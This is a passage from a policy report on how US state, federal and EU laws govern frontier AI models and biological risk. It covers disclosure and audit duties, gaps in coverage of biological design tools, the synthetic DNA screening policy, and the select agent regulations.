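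All three states allow a company to weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. This would make a change like Anthropic's revision of its threshold for new biological weapons more visible, though the state could not reject the change just because it disagreed with the justification.

At each release, a large developer must also summarise its assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can contain all this, so for a model such as Claude Opus 5.5 the law mostly requires a document that Anthropic would have published anyway. The state laws probably make more difference to companies that publish less. They also cover unreleased models, because large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

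The EU law comes closer to setting a standard. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (attempts to make the model behave in unintended ways). Providers must also reduce the risks they find. A company that ran only a few outdated tests could break the law even if it had followed its own plan.

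The Code of Practice offers one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. For biological risk, a signatory has to:

- set measurable tiers of risk, based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached;
- test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be;
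- use qualified independent evaluators as well as its own staff, unless it can find none or the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe;
- go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, and give the AI Office a report that explains the decision.

The company still decides what level of risk is acceptable. Unlike under the American laws, an official can examine that decision and object to it.

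### What an auditor can check

Illinois has gone further than the other states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes its law as adding independent verification to rules that had relied on disclosure. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits either party from having a financial interest in the other, and the developer from making the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

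These are better terms than most outside evaluators have now, but the audit covers compliance. For Claude Mythos 5.1, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic ran the tests it promised in its framework and reviewed its safeguards before release. The law would not require the auditor to judge the difficult part of the decision, which was whether the generalist teams' success in the crop-disease exercise should have outweighed the experts' complaints about the model. The law requires the auditor to have access to expertise in AI model safety but doesn't mention expertise in biology.

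California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, could eventually produce auditors who judge the risk itself. It provides for "independent verification organizations", which the state recognises as expert in assessing an AI system's risks. But GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a legislation tracker's page with the full text, shows that the law does not require any developer to hire one. The main incentive is that a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from a model may treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Neither law mentions biology in the accounts or text available so far, and SB 813's criteria may not exist until the end of 2027.

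### Fines and withdrawal from the market

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million, while the highest fine for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million. A state could fine a company for several violations at once, but it would take hundreds of violations to reach $600 million.

The Commission's other powers may matter more than its fines. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93 it can also withdraw or recall a model, or restrict its availability. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have no such power, and neither do the three American states under these laws.

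The Commission does not license models in advance, so a dangerous one could be on sale before officials act. Recall is also of limited use for an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded it can keep their copies. Enforcement began less than four months ago, so it is not yet clear how firmly the Commission will use its powers in a dispute over biological risk.

### Why most biological design tools fall outside

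All of these laws apply only to models that pass a test of generality. The American laws define a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A tool that proposes protein sequences is not designed for general output, and it probably fails the other two parts as well. The EU Act similarly requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a general-purpose model will normally have been trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and be able to produce language, or to turn text into images or video. Most design tools do none of these things.

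The EU Act comes close to including them. Annex XIII lists what the Commission may consider when deciding whether a model trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has systemic risk, and it gives "biological sequences" as an example of a relevant type of input or output. But the Commission can apply that list only to general-purpose models, so the list might cover a language model that also reads genomes but not a tool that only designs proteins.

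Computing power would exclude most design tools even without the generality test. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each unit of data. The largest version of Evo 2, the open genome model, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA:

6 × (40 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (9.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

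Evo 2's figure is about a fifth of the EU's, about one forty-fifth of the states' and about 22 times the threshold for biological models in President Biden's revoked order. That order would have required a report to the government about a model of this size, but none of the current laws is likely to cover it.

The revenue test excludes most of the remaining tools, because universities, non-profit institutes and small biotechnology companies develop many of these tools. A university may have income above $500 million, but New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. The EU Act excludes models that their makers develop and use solely for scientific research.

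The state laws are also unlikely to cover a small company that adapts someone else's model. They add the computing power of later training to that of the original run, so the adapted model may count as a frontier model. But in California and New York, a "frontier developer" must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the frontier-model threshold themselves. A start-up that gives a large open-weight model some extra training on virus data would not qualify. This is a serious gap, because extra training partly restored the abilities that Evo 2's developers had tried to leave out.

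The laws apply more clearly to general-purpose models that operate design tools. If a large developer's language model runs protein-design software for a user, the developer has to consider the risk from that use. The state laws exclude harm from a model in combination with other software only if the model "did not materially contribute". That would be hard to argue if the model chose the software, prepared its inputs and corrected its errors. The laws also apply more clearly to a biological version of a very large language model, such as GPT-Rosalind-5.5, assuming that the original model's training was above the threshold.

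California's SB 53 leaves out smaller models, but it includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the updates are meant to keep them focused on the most advanced general models and well-resourced companies.

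Lowering the thresholds would be a poor solution. It wouldn't affect specialised tools while the generality test remained, and removing that test too could bring in hundreds of academic projects with no connection to dangerous pathogens. A trigger based on sensitive training data, such as data in the top Biosecurity Data Levels, would be more precise because it could apply regardless of the model's size or developer, but no state has tried this.

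### The federal position

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The Congressional Research Service says Congress could turn existing policies into law, write new legislation, or leave the subject to the executive branch and oversee the results.

The most relevant bill is the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, or S. 3952, which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced in February. It would give CAISI a statutory basis and set up a government testing programme whose priorities would include chemical and biological threats. Unusually, it mentions design tools, and would also require officials to consider whether their tests could apply to AI systems that are trained primarily on biological sequence data and could help create a pandemic or a biological weapon.

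S. 3952 would not oblige developers to carry out any assessments. Companies would volunteer their models for testing, and the bill would give the head of NIST no new enforcement power. One of its sponsors, Maria Cantwell, described it as a way to develop voluntary standards and conduct testing, according to MeriTalk. Like the Risky Research Review Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. A House bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, is broader, but the American Action Forum's summary of it focuses on whistleblowers, cybersecurity, education and research.

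The White House has preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on what they called super intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as NDTV Profit reported. Illinois, by contrast, will legally require large developers to have an external auditor from 2028.

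The president has also tried to limit state regulation of AI through an executive order, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Hochul signed the RAISE Act shortly after he issued the order. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Under its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a single clause in a federal statute could end the duties it imposes on developers, whether or not Congress replaced them.

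The framework that Anthropic proposed to governments in June 2026 has two parts, according to the Congressional Research Service. One would require developers of the most advanced models to test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, and answer to a government agency. The other contains measures to help society withstand biological and cyber threats that AI may make worse. The framework covers biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and AI that automates research and development. The state laws do not list the last of these as a catastrophic risk.

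The part on preparing society matters for biology because an attacker might use an open model, a foreign model or no AI at all. Better outbreak detection would help in all of these cases, while a duty on American developers would help only in some. Anthropic has an interest in the proposal because it already does most of what the proposal would require, and some of its competitors do less. This is a reason to examine the details carefully, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

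### State laws, one federal law, or neither

Supporters of state laws argue mainly that nobody else is acting. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, made the same point about Washington in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have largely copied it.

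The laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough to weaken, for now, the usual objection that companies will face fifty different sets of rules. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and argues that together they create a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states. A company could probably write one framework in the detail that New York requires, have it audited for Illinois, and use it in California too. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), however, warns of an emerging patchwork. The remaining differences, such as 15 days to report an incident in one state and 72 hours in the others, are inconvenient but not a good reason to have no law.

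A better argument for a federal law, at least for biological weapons, is that federal testers can draw on classified knowledge about them, which a state emergency office generally can't. A federal agency could also compare results from every developer and connect them with the rules on laboratories, DNA orders and exports. The states have left some room for a federal law. California and New York can accept incident reports made under equivalent federal rules, and Illinois can accept federal compliance in place of its whole act if the federal rules include an equivalent audit.

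The case for leaving risk assessment to developers is that they know their models best and can change a test in days, while a legislature may take years. Laws can also rely on measures that become outdated, and 10<sup>26</sup> operations may be one of them. The California and New York legislatures accept part of this argument, since both found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. But they also found that some developers report too little or inconsistently, and a voluntary system works worst with those companies.

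The argument for self-regulation is strong for choosing the tests but weak for letting companies withhold the results or ignore their own frameworks, which are the two problems the state laws mostly address. A federal law could replace the state laws with little loss if it kept the published results, the penalties and the Illinois audit. If Congress overrode the state laws and relied on the White House accord instead, developers would no longer have any legal duty in the United States to assess biological risk before releasing a model.

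## Ordering synthetic DNA: what buyers, suppliers and NIST must do

Rules on AI developers cannot stop every dangerous design, but a design remains a text file until someone makes the DNA. Most laboratories buy their DNA from a supplier, which builds the molecule from the sequence of letters they send and ships it to them. Synthesis screening means checking the order and the customer before the supplier makes the DNA. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, calls suppliers the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists.

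This checkpoint has practical advantages over earlier ones. A supplier sees the exact sequence and knows who is paying for it and where it is going, while the developer of a downloaded design tool may know none of this. Screening also doesn't interfere with most research. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes its purpose as stopping dangerous genetic material from being shipped without scrutiny, not reviewing every experiment. The main disadvantage is that one careless supplier can undermine the screening done by all the others.

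The White House released its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026. ("Nucleic acid" means DNA or RNA.) The policy is the first to require federally funded researchers to buy from officially approved suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Science*.

### One order, from the laboratory to the parcel

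The university team that used a model to predict how an influenza virus might change now wants DNA for a few of the predicted versions. Its university has federal life-science grants.

The team must first choose a supplier. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains, recipients and subrecipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". A subrecipient gets its share of a grant through another organisation, as a small company working for the university might. The rule seems to cover all of a recipient's orders, whichever grant pays for them, so the university should not assume that it can use an uncertified supplier when a private donor pays. The terms of its awards should settle this. Because one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, many universities will probably block uncertified suppliers in their purchasing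 systems.

If the order is at least 50 nucleotides (letters of DNA or RNA) long, the supplier must run it through a NIST-verified screener, which looks for sequences of concern. The screener may well flag this order, since the team designed the sequences to resemble a real virus.

A supplier can still fill a flagged order. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writes that his DNA company and others like it investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decide whether to make the sequence. *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, from the health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), summarises the department's 2023 guidance, which recommends verifying everyone who will receive a sequence of concern, including the end user. A purchasing clerk's name is therefore not enough. The team can probably save time by sending the supplier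 its biosafety approval and a short account of the experiment.

A supplier's agreement to make the DNA does not mean the July 2026 research policy allows the experiment. The supplier asks whether the customer has a legitimate use for the sequence, but it does not have to decide whether the work is DGOF research. The team must assess that itself before ordering.

The verified screener reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it could not resolve. The FBI may therefore learn of the influenza order even if the supplier resolves its concern with one phone call. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens routinely place such orders, so many reports will concern harmless work, but the authorities will be able to see patterns across suppliers that no company could see alone.

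The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years. After a suspicious outbreak, investigators could use them to find out who had ordered related sequences, though the records won't prevent an attack.

If the university breaks the rules, it faces the same penalties as under the July 2026 research policy, from loss of funding to damages under the False Claims Act. A supplier that takes no federal money has less to lose directly, but without certification it could no longer sell to federally funded customers.

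### When the laboratory makes its own DNA

The team might not need a supplier for each order, because a benchtop synthesiser can make DNA in the laboratory. The same purchasing rule applies to these machines. The 2024 framework, which the new policy replaced, covered their sale, but checking the buyer does little to show what the machine will make five years later. Under the new policy, the machine itself must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. The policy allows only limited offline use, under conditions that NIST has verified.

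The rules are less clear about DNA from a colleague. The government's attestation form for the 2024 framework, reproduced by OMB.report, defined a provider as an entity that makes and distributes synthetic DNA or RNA as a transactional service, as opposed to a scientist collaborating with a colleague. A university facility that makes DNA for other laboratories for a fee looks more like a provider than a collaborator, so it should ask its funder whether it needs certification under the new policy.

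### What NIST has to finish by October 2027

王 reports that the government will phase in the policy over 340 days. Counting from 5 November 2026, that period ends on 11 October 2027, which agrees with the Nuclear Threat Initiative's date of October 2027 for full force. NIST has to do most of the technical work:

- write the standards for screening and verification;
- maintain the list of sequences of concern, and the algorithm for deciding what counts as one;
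- verify screeners, as well as the conditions for using benchtop machines offline;
- red-team screeners and suppliers to find out what they miss;
- standardise the deadlines and procedures for reports.

These tasks depend on one another. NIST cannot verify a screener until it has a standard, a supplier needs a verified screener to qualify, and a university needs qualified suppliers to buy from. If the standards are late, either the later dates will have to move or laboratories will face a rule they cannot follow.

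NIST can build on its existing programme, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, which works with outside partners to improve screening standards. A draft NIST guide for suppliers also appears as an annex to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a report from EBRC, an engineering biology research consortium. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recommends basing enforceable rules on NIST's "maturing" benchmarks, which measure what screening systems can do.

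Money is a bigger worry, because the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". 王 reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, told *Science* that NIST has much to do in little time without knowing whether the funds will arrive. A House bill, H.R. 3029, would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's work on screening from 2026 to 2030, according to the text on Congress.wiki. But the sum would come out of money authorised for NIST's laboratories generally, so the bill would not necessarily increase the agency's budget. Congress would also have to appropriate the money.

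### From voluntary checks to certified suppliers

Screening of synthetic DNA began with companies. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that someone could build a virus without a sample of it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the rules from that event and reports that private developers were producing screening software by the mid-2000s. In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter ordered parts of the smallpox genome by post. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* treats this as evidence of the risk from an unregulated industry.

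Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common screening protocol. Gammack calls the protocol useful but "largely an honor system", because members only promise to follow it and ask one another to comply. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale.

The 2023 guidance was also voluntary. It recommended that suppliers, customers and makers of benchtop machines identify sequences of concern, check who would receive them and keep records. In April 2024 the White House science office turned much of this into a funding condition. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that recipients of federal life-science money were to buy only from suppliers and manufacturers that followed the framework.

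| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier complies | The supplier's own statement | Certification, with testing by NIST |
| Screening software | The supplier's choice, with NIST standards where available | A screener that NIST has verified |
| Length | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides within an order, with a change planned for October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
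| Who identifies sequences of concern | The supplier, using federal definitions | NIST, through its list and algorithm |
| Benchtop machines | Checks at the time of sale | Checks at sale, and a screener's approval for each job |
| Reports to the authorities | From suppliers | From suppliers and directly from screeners |

The change in the first row may be the most important. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* shows how little a buyer could learn under the old system. In three sentences, the company recognises that federally funded customers must use compliant suppliers, attests that it complies, and promises to update the statement if anything changes. A buyer could not tell from this how well the company's screening worked, even if the statement was true. Endy considers the move from voluntary to verified checks real progress.

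The two length requirements apply to slightly different things. Under the 2024 framework, the software checked every stretch of 200 consecutive nucleotides in an order. In the new policy, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes it, 50 nucleotides is the minimum length of an order that needs screening. NIST's standards will have to specify how closely a screener examines the sequence within a longer order.

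The May 2025 executive order left the old framework in doubt, and its status was still unsettled when its second stage was due. ChinaTalk describes the framework as "nixed", but Ram, writing on 2 October 2026, still expected its stricter definition of sequences of concern to take effect on 13 October, and noted that the government had not issued the promised guidance. The replacement came out 23 days after that date. Suppliers had therefore spent a year and a half unsure which federal standard to prepare for.

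### Screening by resemblance and by function

The simplest way to screen an order is to have software compare it with a database of known sequences and find the closest match. Under the "Best Match" rule in the 2024 framework, a sequence was of concern if its closest match belonged to a federally regulated agent, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). These were the agents on the select agent list and, for international orders, also those on the Commerce Department's export control list.

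Related organisms share many genes, so the rule did not treat a gene as a sequence of concern if a dangerous bacterium and a harmless relative had exactly the same version of it. Suppliers could also exempt a sequence that matched a regulated agent but posed no known risk of disease or toxicity.

Screening by resemblance has the same strengths and weaknesses as the lists in the older research policies. It is quick and consistent, but it may delay a vaccine laboratory's order for a harmless gene from a listed virus, and it may miss a gene for a dangerous toxin because the gene comes from an unlisted organism.

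Screening by function would flag a stretch of DNA if it helped an organism cause disease or produced a toxin, even if its source was not on any list. The 2024 framework had scheduled this change for 13 October 2026. Function is a better test of danger but much harder to apply, because scientists don't know what many genes do, and a gene's effect can depend on the organism that carries it. Without official guidance, each supplier would have had to decide how much evidence of a harmful function was enough.

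AI makes the choice more pressing because people can use design tools to change a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function. In October 2025, a study in *Science* reported that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade screening software in computer tests, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The study did not show that the designs would be dangerous. The quick response is encouraging, but it depended on researchers finding the weakness first and suppliers installing the updates. That work needs funding every year, which is another reason NIST's budget matters.

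A central list and algorithm would spare suppliers from making these scientific judgements separately, but an error by NIST could then affect every certified supplier at once. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, calls for policies that leave enough uncertainty that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. So NIST will have to publish enough for companies to build reliable screeners without showing attackers how to evade them.

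### The limits that critics name

As with the July 2026 research policy, the largest gap is privately funded work, because customers without federal funding may still buy from a supplier that does not screen. The synthesis policy says officials should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but the Nuclear Threat Initiative finds no mechanism for enforcing this.

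The government is relying on the market to extend screening beyond federally funded customers. A supplier that wants those customers needs a verified screener, and may find it easier to screen everyone than to run two systems. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes the policy will push companies to do this, according to 王. The effect could be large among suppliers that sell mainly to universities. It will be weakest where it matters most, among suppliers that serve only private customers and can undercut their competitors by not screening. The policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. The consortium has not solved this problem either, and the Congressional Research Service reported in mid-November that it was not yet clear how the consortium would incorporate the new policy into its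 protocol.

The rules for benchtop synthesisers apply only to new machines, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out, which leaves another gap for those already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but does not require this. Such offers will probably appeal most to laboratories that already wanted a newer model. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their strategy, but as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing them.

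Esvelt regards the exemption for sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides as a weakness, and Monrad and colleagues say that technical advances have made it important to screen shorter fragments too. Lowering the minimum length would mean screening many more routine purchases, because laboratories use short pieces of DNA in everyday tests. The best minimum probably depends on whether better software can screen short sequences without producing too many false alarms.

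Esvelt adds that the policy will create a lot of work for biosafety officers, who are also preparing for the July 2026 research policy. Many institutions will have to set up a review committee by January and change their purchasing rules by October. Each policy seems manageable alone, but a small college may have only one person to do both jobs.

Gronvall's broader objection is that people can alter DNA in many ways without having it synthesised from scratch. She supports screening but calls it only one of many tools, and would put more resources into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences that work whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. This is a strong argument against relying on screening alone, but it gives little reason to leave the gaps in screening open, since closing them would cost much less than preparing hospitals for a pandemic.

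### Bills that would cover every supplier

Congress could require a supplier to screen orders no matter who its customers are. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026, with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, as co-sponsor. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* says the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening of orders and customers. The bill would also create a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. Officials would have to assess all federal biosecurity powers and begin to fix the gaps as far as current law allows.

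The bill would apply to every supplier that sells to US customers, including foreign companies that ship DNA to American laboratories, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an article from AEI, a think tank that favours universal screening. The bill would also provide for audits and adversarial testing, so that regulators would not have to rely on suppliers' own assurances.

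The House bill, H.R. 10197, is newer. It was introduced on 31 August 2026 and sent to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) gives the bill's purpose as improving the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". That phrase refers to Congress's constitutional power over trade, which lets it regulate private companies whether or not they take federal money. ChinaTalk describes a House bill from Representatives Pfluger and Houlahan, probably this one, as narrower than the Senate's.

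The Nuclear Threat Initiative sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them. Its preferred law would cover suppliers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines, and would apply to sales to both American and foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have one year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years, twice as often as the White House policy requires. NIST would test screeners, including against AI-designed sequences. The organisation hopes for a law early in the next Congress, so members would have to reintroduce the bills.

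California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar duties within the state. Gammack, writing while the bill was pending, credits California for acting but argues that customers could easily route orders around a patchwork of state laws. The governor had until 30 September 2026 to sign this year's bills, so a supplier operating in California should check whether this one became law.

The objection to a patchwork of state laws is stronger for DNA than for AI models. A large AI developer will not give up the California market, so the state's law can influence what the company does everywhere. But a small DNA supplier can refuse Californian customers or operate from another state, and a customer determined to avoid screening may only need an address elsewhere. A state law could still serve as a model for Congress, or as a minimum standard for California's many biotechnology companies.

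As with research oversight, the main argument for a statute is stability. *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warned that "policy whiplash" between administrations could weaken the incentive to invest in screening. ARI also wanted the statute to include a process for updating the technical rules, so that scientific changes would not require a new law.

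### The June 2026 open letter and the objections

GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that on 3 June 2026 a group of scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published a letter calling for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. They wanted the rules to cover equipment for making DNA and RNA as well as orders. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American DNA suppliers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, one of the letter's organisers.

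The case for mandatory screening is that AI is making design easier, and voluntary screening protects the public only if nearly all suppliers take part. A malicious customer would look for the suppliers least likely to volunteer. A mandate would also stop suppliers that already screen from losing sales to those that don't.

Many of the signatories have something to gain. DNA suppliers bear most of the cost of screening, so the heads of AI companies were supporting a safeguard that would cost their companies little. Established suppliers already have screening systems, while a new competitor would have to buy or build one. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, among the risks of the current push for legislation. Congress should therefore check that a small company could comply at a reasonable cost. Hopkins also recommends expanding the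 independent screening industry, which could help small suppliers that have no biosecurity staff.

Another objection is that screening may not stay effective. Monrad and colleagues, who have funded this work for years, write that AI agents may already make many screening protocols inadequate without further fixes. They acknowledge that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it a lower priority. Their targets for 2030 are also modest. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Even if the industry met both targets, some suppliers would not be screening, and some of those that did would miss sequences of concern.

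This uncertainty affects how Congress should write a law more than whether it should pass one. A law that specified a sequence length or a particular kind of software could be out of date within a few years. A law that required every supplier to pass regular tests, and let NIST make the tests harder, would have a better chance of keeping up. Failed tests would also show when screening had stopped working.

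No American law can cover a sale between a foreign supplier and a foreign customer. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and argues that a purely American system would reduce the risk without removing it. Hopkins expects some foreign suppliers to screen because they would have to meet American standards to sell to American customers, but companies that never sell to the United States would not have that incentive.

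## Checking the pathogen, export and investment laws

The rules on research grants and DNA orders mostly apply to people who take federal money, but some older US laws apply to everyone. The select agent rules control who may hold certain pathogens, a criminal statute bans biological weapons, and export controls cover what leaves the country. The Treasury also restricts some investments abroad and now proposes to add biotechnology to those restrictions. A university still has to check these laws after a funder approves its project, because that approval doesn't replace a registration or an export licence.

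### How a pathogen gets on the select agent list

Two agencies run the Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in the Department of Health and Human Services, regulates pathogens and toxins that threaten people. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), in the Department of Agriculture, regulates those that threaten animals, plants or products made from them. APHIS acts under a separate statute, the U.S. Code's *Enhancing Controls on Dangerous Biological Agents and Toxins*. Both agencies regulate "overlap" agents such as anthrax and Nipah virus.

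The health secretary decides what goes on the health department's list. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the secretary to consider how an agent affects people, how contagious it is, how it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines work against it. The secretary must also consult scientific experts and review the list at least every two years. The extra security that comes with listing can discourage useful work. When APHIS and its partners last reviewed the animal and plant agents, they also considered whether listing an agent would seriously hold back research on the disease.

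Changes to the list take a long time. APHIS first asked for comments on several possible removals on 17 March 2020, and the final rules came out on 17 December 2024 (APHIS, 2024). The rules removed five agents, including three species of *Brucella*, a group of bacteria that infect livestock and people (Federal Select Agent Program, *2025 SA Grams*, 2025). They also moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, the group with stricter security requirements (Federal Select Agent Program, *2024 SA Grams*, 2024).

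### Registration, staff checks and inspections

Nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate of registration, unless an exemption applies. The health department's procedure is in the eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, part of the online Code of Federal Regulations:

1. The organisation appoints a Responsible Official, who must have the authority to make it comply and must be physically present at the site.
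2. It applies to CDC or APHIS, and may have to submit its plans for security, biosafety and emergencies.
3. The Justice Department carries out a security risk assessment of the organisation, the Responsible Official and the people who own or control the organisation. Public universities need the assessment only for the official.
4. The agency may inspect the site before it issues the certificate.

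The certificate lasts for up to three years and covers one location, specific agents and specific activities. A laboratory that wants to start a different kind of work with the same agent needs an amendment first.

Everyone with access to the agent also needs individual approval, again for up to three years. "Access" includes the ability to gain possession, so a technician who never works with the agent but could open its freezer needs approval too. The Justice Department checks each name against criminal, immigration and national security databases. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* bars several groups, among them people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug users, and people in the country illegally. Officials may also refuse anyone an intelligence or law enforcement agency reasonably suspects of involvement in terrorism.

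The organisation must assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access to Tier 1 agents, and keep assessing them afterwards. A laboratory normally needs authorisation before sending any select agent to another laboratory, and the recipient must be registered for that agent. Inspectors can arrive without warning and copy records. A laboratory must report a theft or loss immediately, even if it later recovers the material.

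Diagnostic laboratories have an exemption because they can't know in advance what a patient's sample contains. If they identify a select agent, they must report it and generally transfer or destroy it within seven days.

Breaking the rules can bring a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before any adjustment for inflation. Knowingly possessing a select agent without registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, or up to ten for someone in one of the barred groups.

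A few experiments need the health secretary's approval as well as registration. One kind gives a select agent drug resistance that it isn't known to acquire naturally, if the change could make disease harder to control. The others involve genes for the most lethal toxins, and hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. This list is much shorter than the seven outcomes in the July 2026 research policy, but it applies whoever pays for the work, including private companies that take no federal grants.

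### When DNA or a modified organism counts as a select agent

The health department's rules also cover some genetic material and engineered organisms:

- DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus;
- recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA that encodes the toxic form of a listed toxin, if a living cell or a laboratory system can use it to make the toxin;
- any listed agent that someone has genetically modified.

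A laboratory that builds a listed virus from synthetic DNA needs the same registration as one that receives the virus from a colleague. However, the regulations define recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids as molecules, so a sequence stored on a computer is not a select agent, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. The laboratory must be registered by the time the regulated molecule exists.

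The third category also includes modifications that weaken an agent. A laboratory can ask the department to exclude a weakened strain, but it must show that the strain poses no severe threat. If someone later restores the strain's virulence, the full rules apply again.

The university team designing future versions of an influenza virus has little to check on the health department's list, where the only influenza virus is a reconstructed form of the 1918 pandemic strain. A team working with a bird virus would also have to check the Agriculture Department's list.

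### The ban on biological weapons

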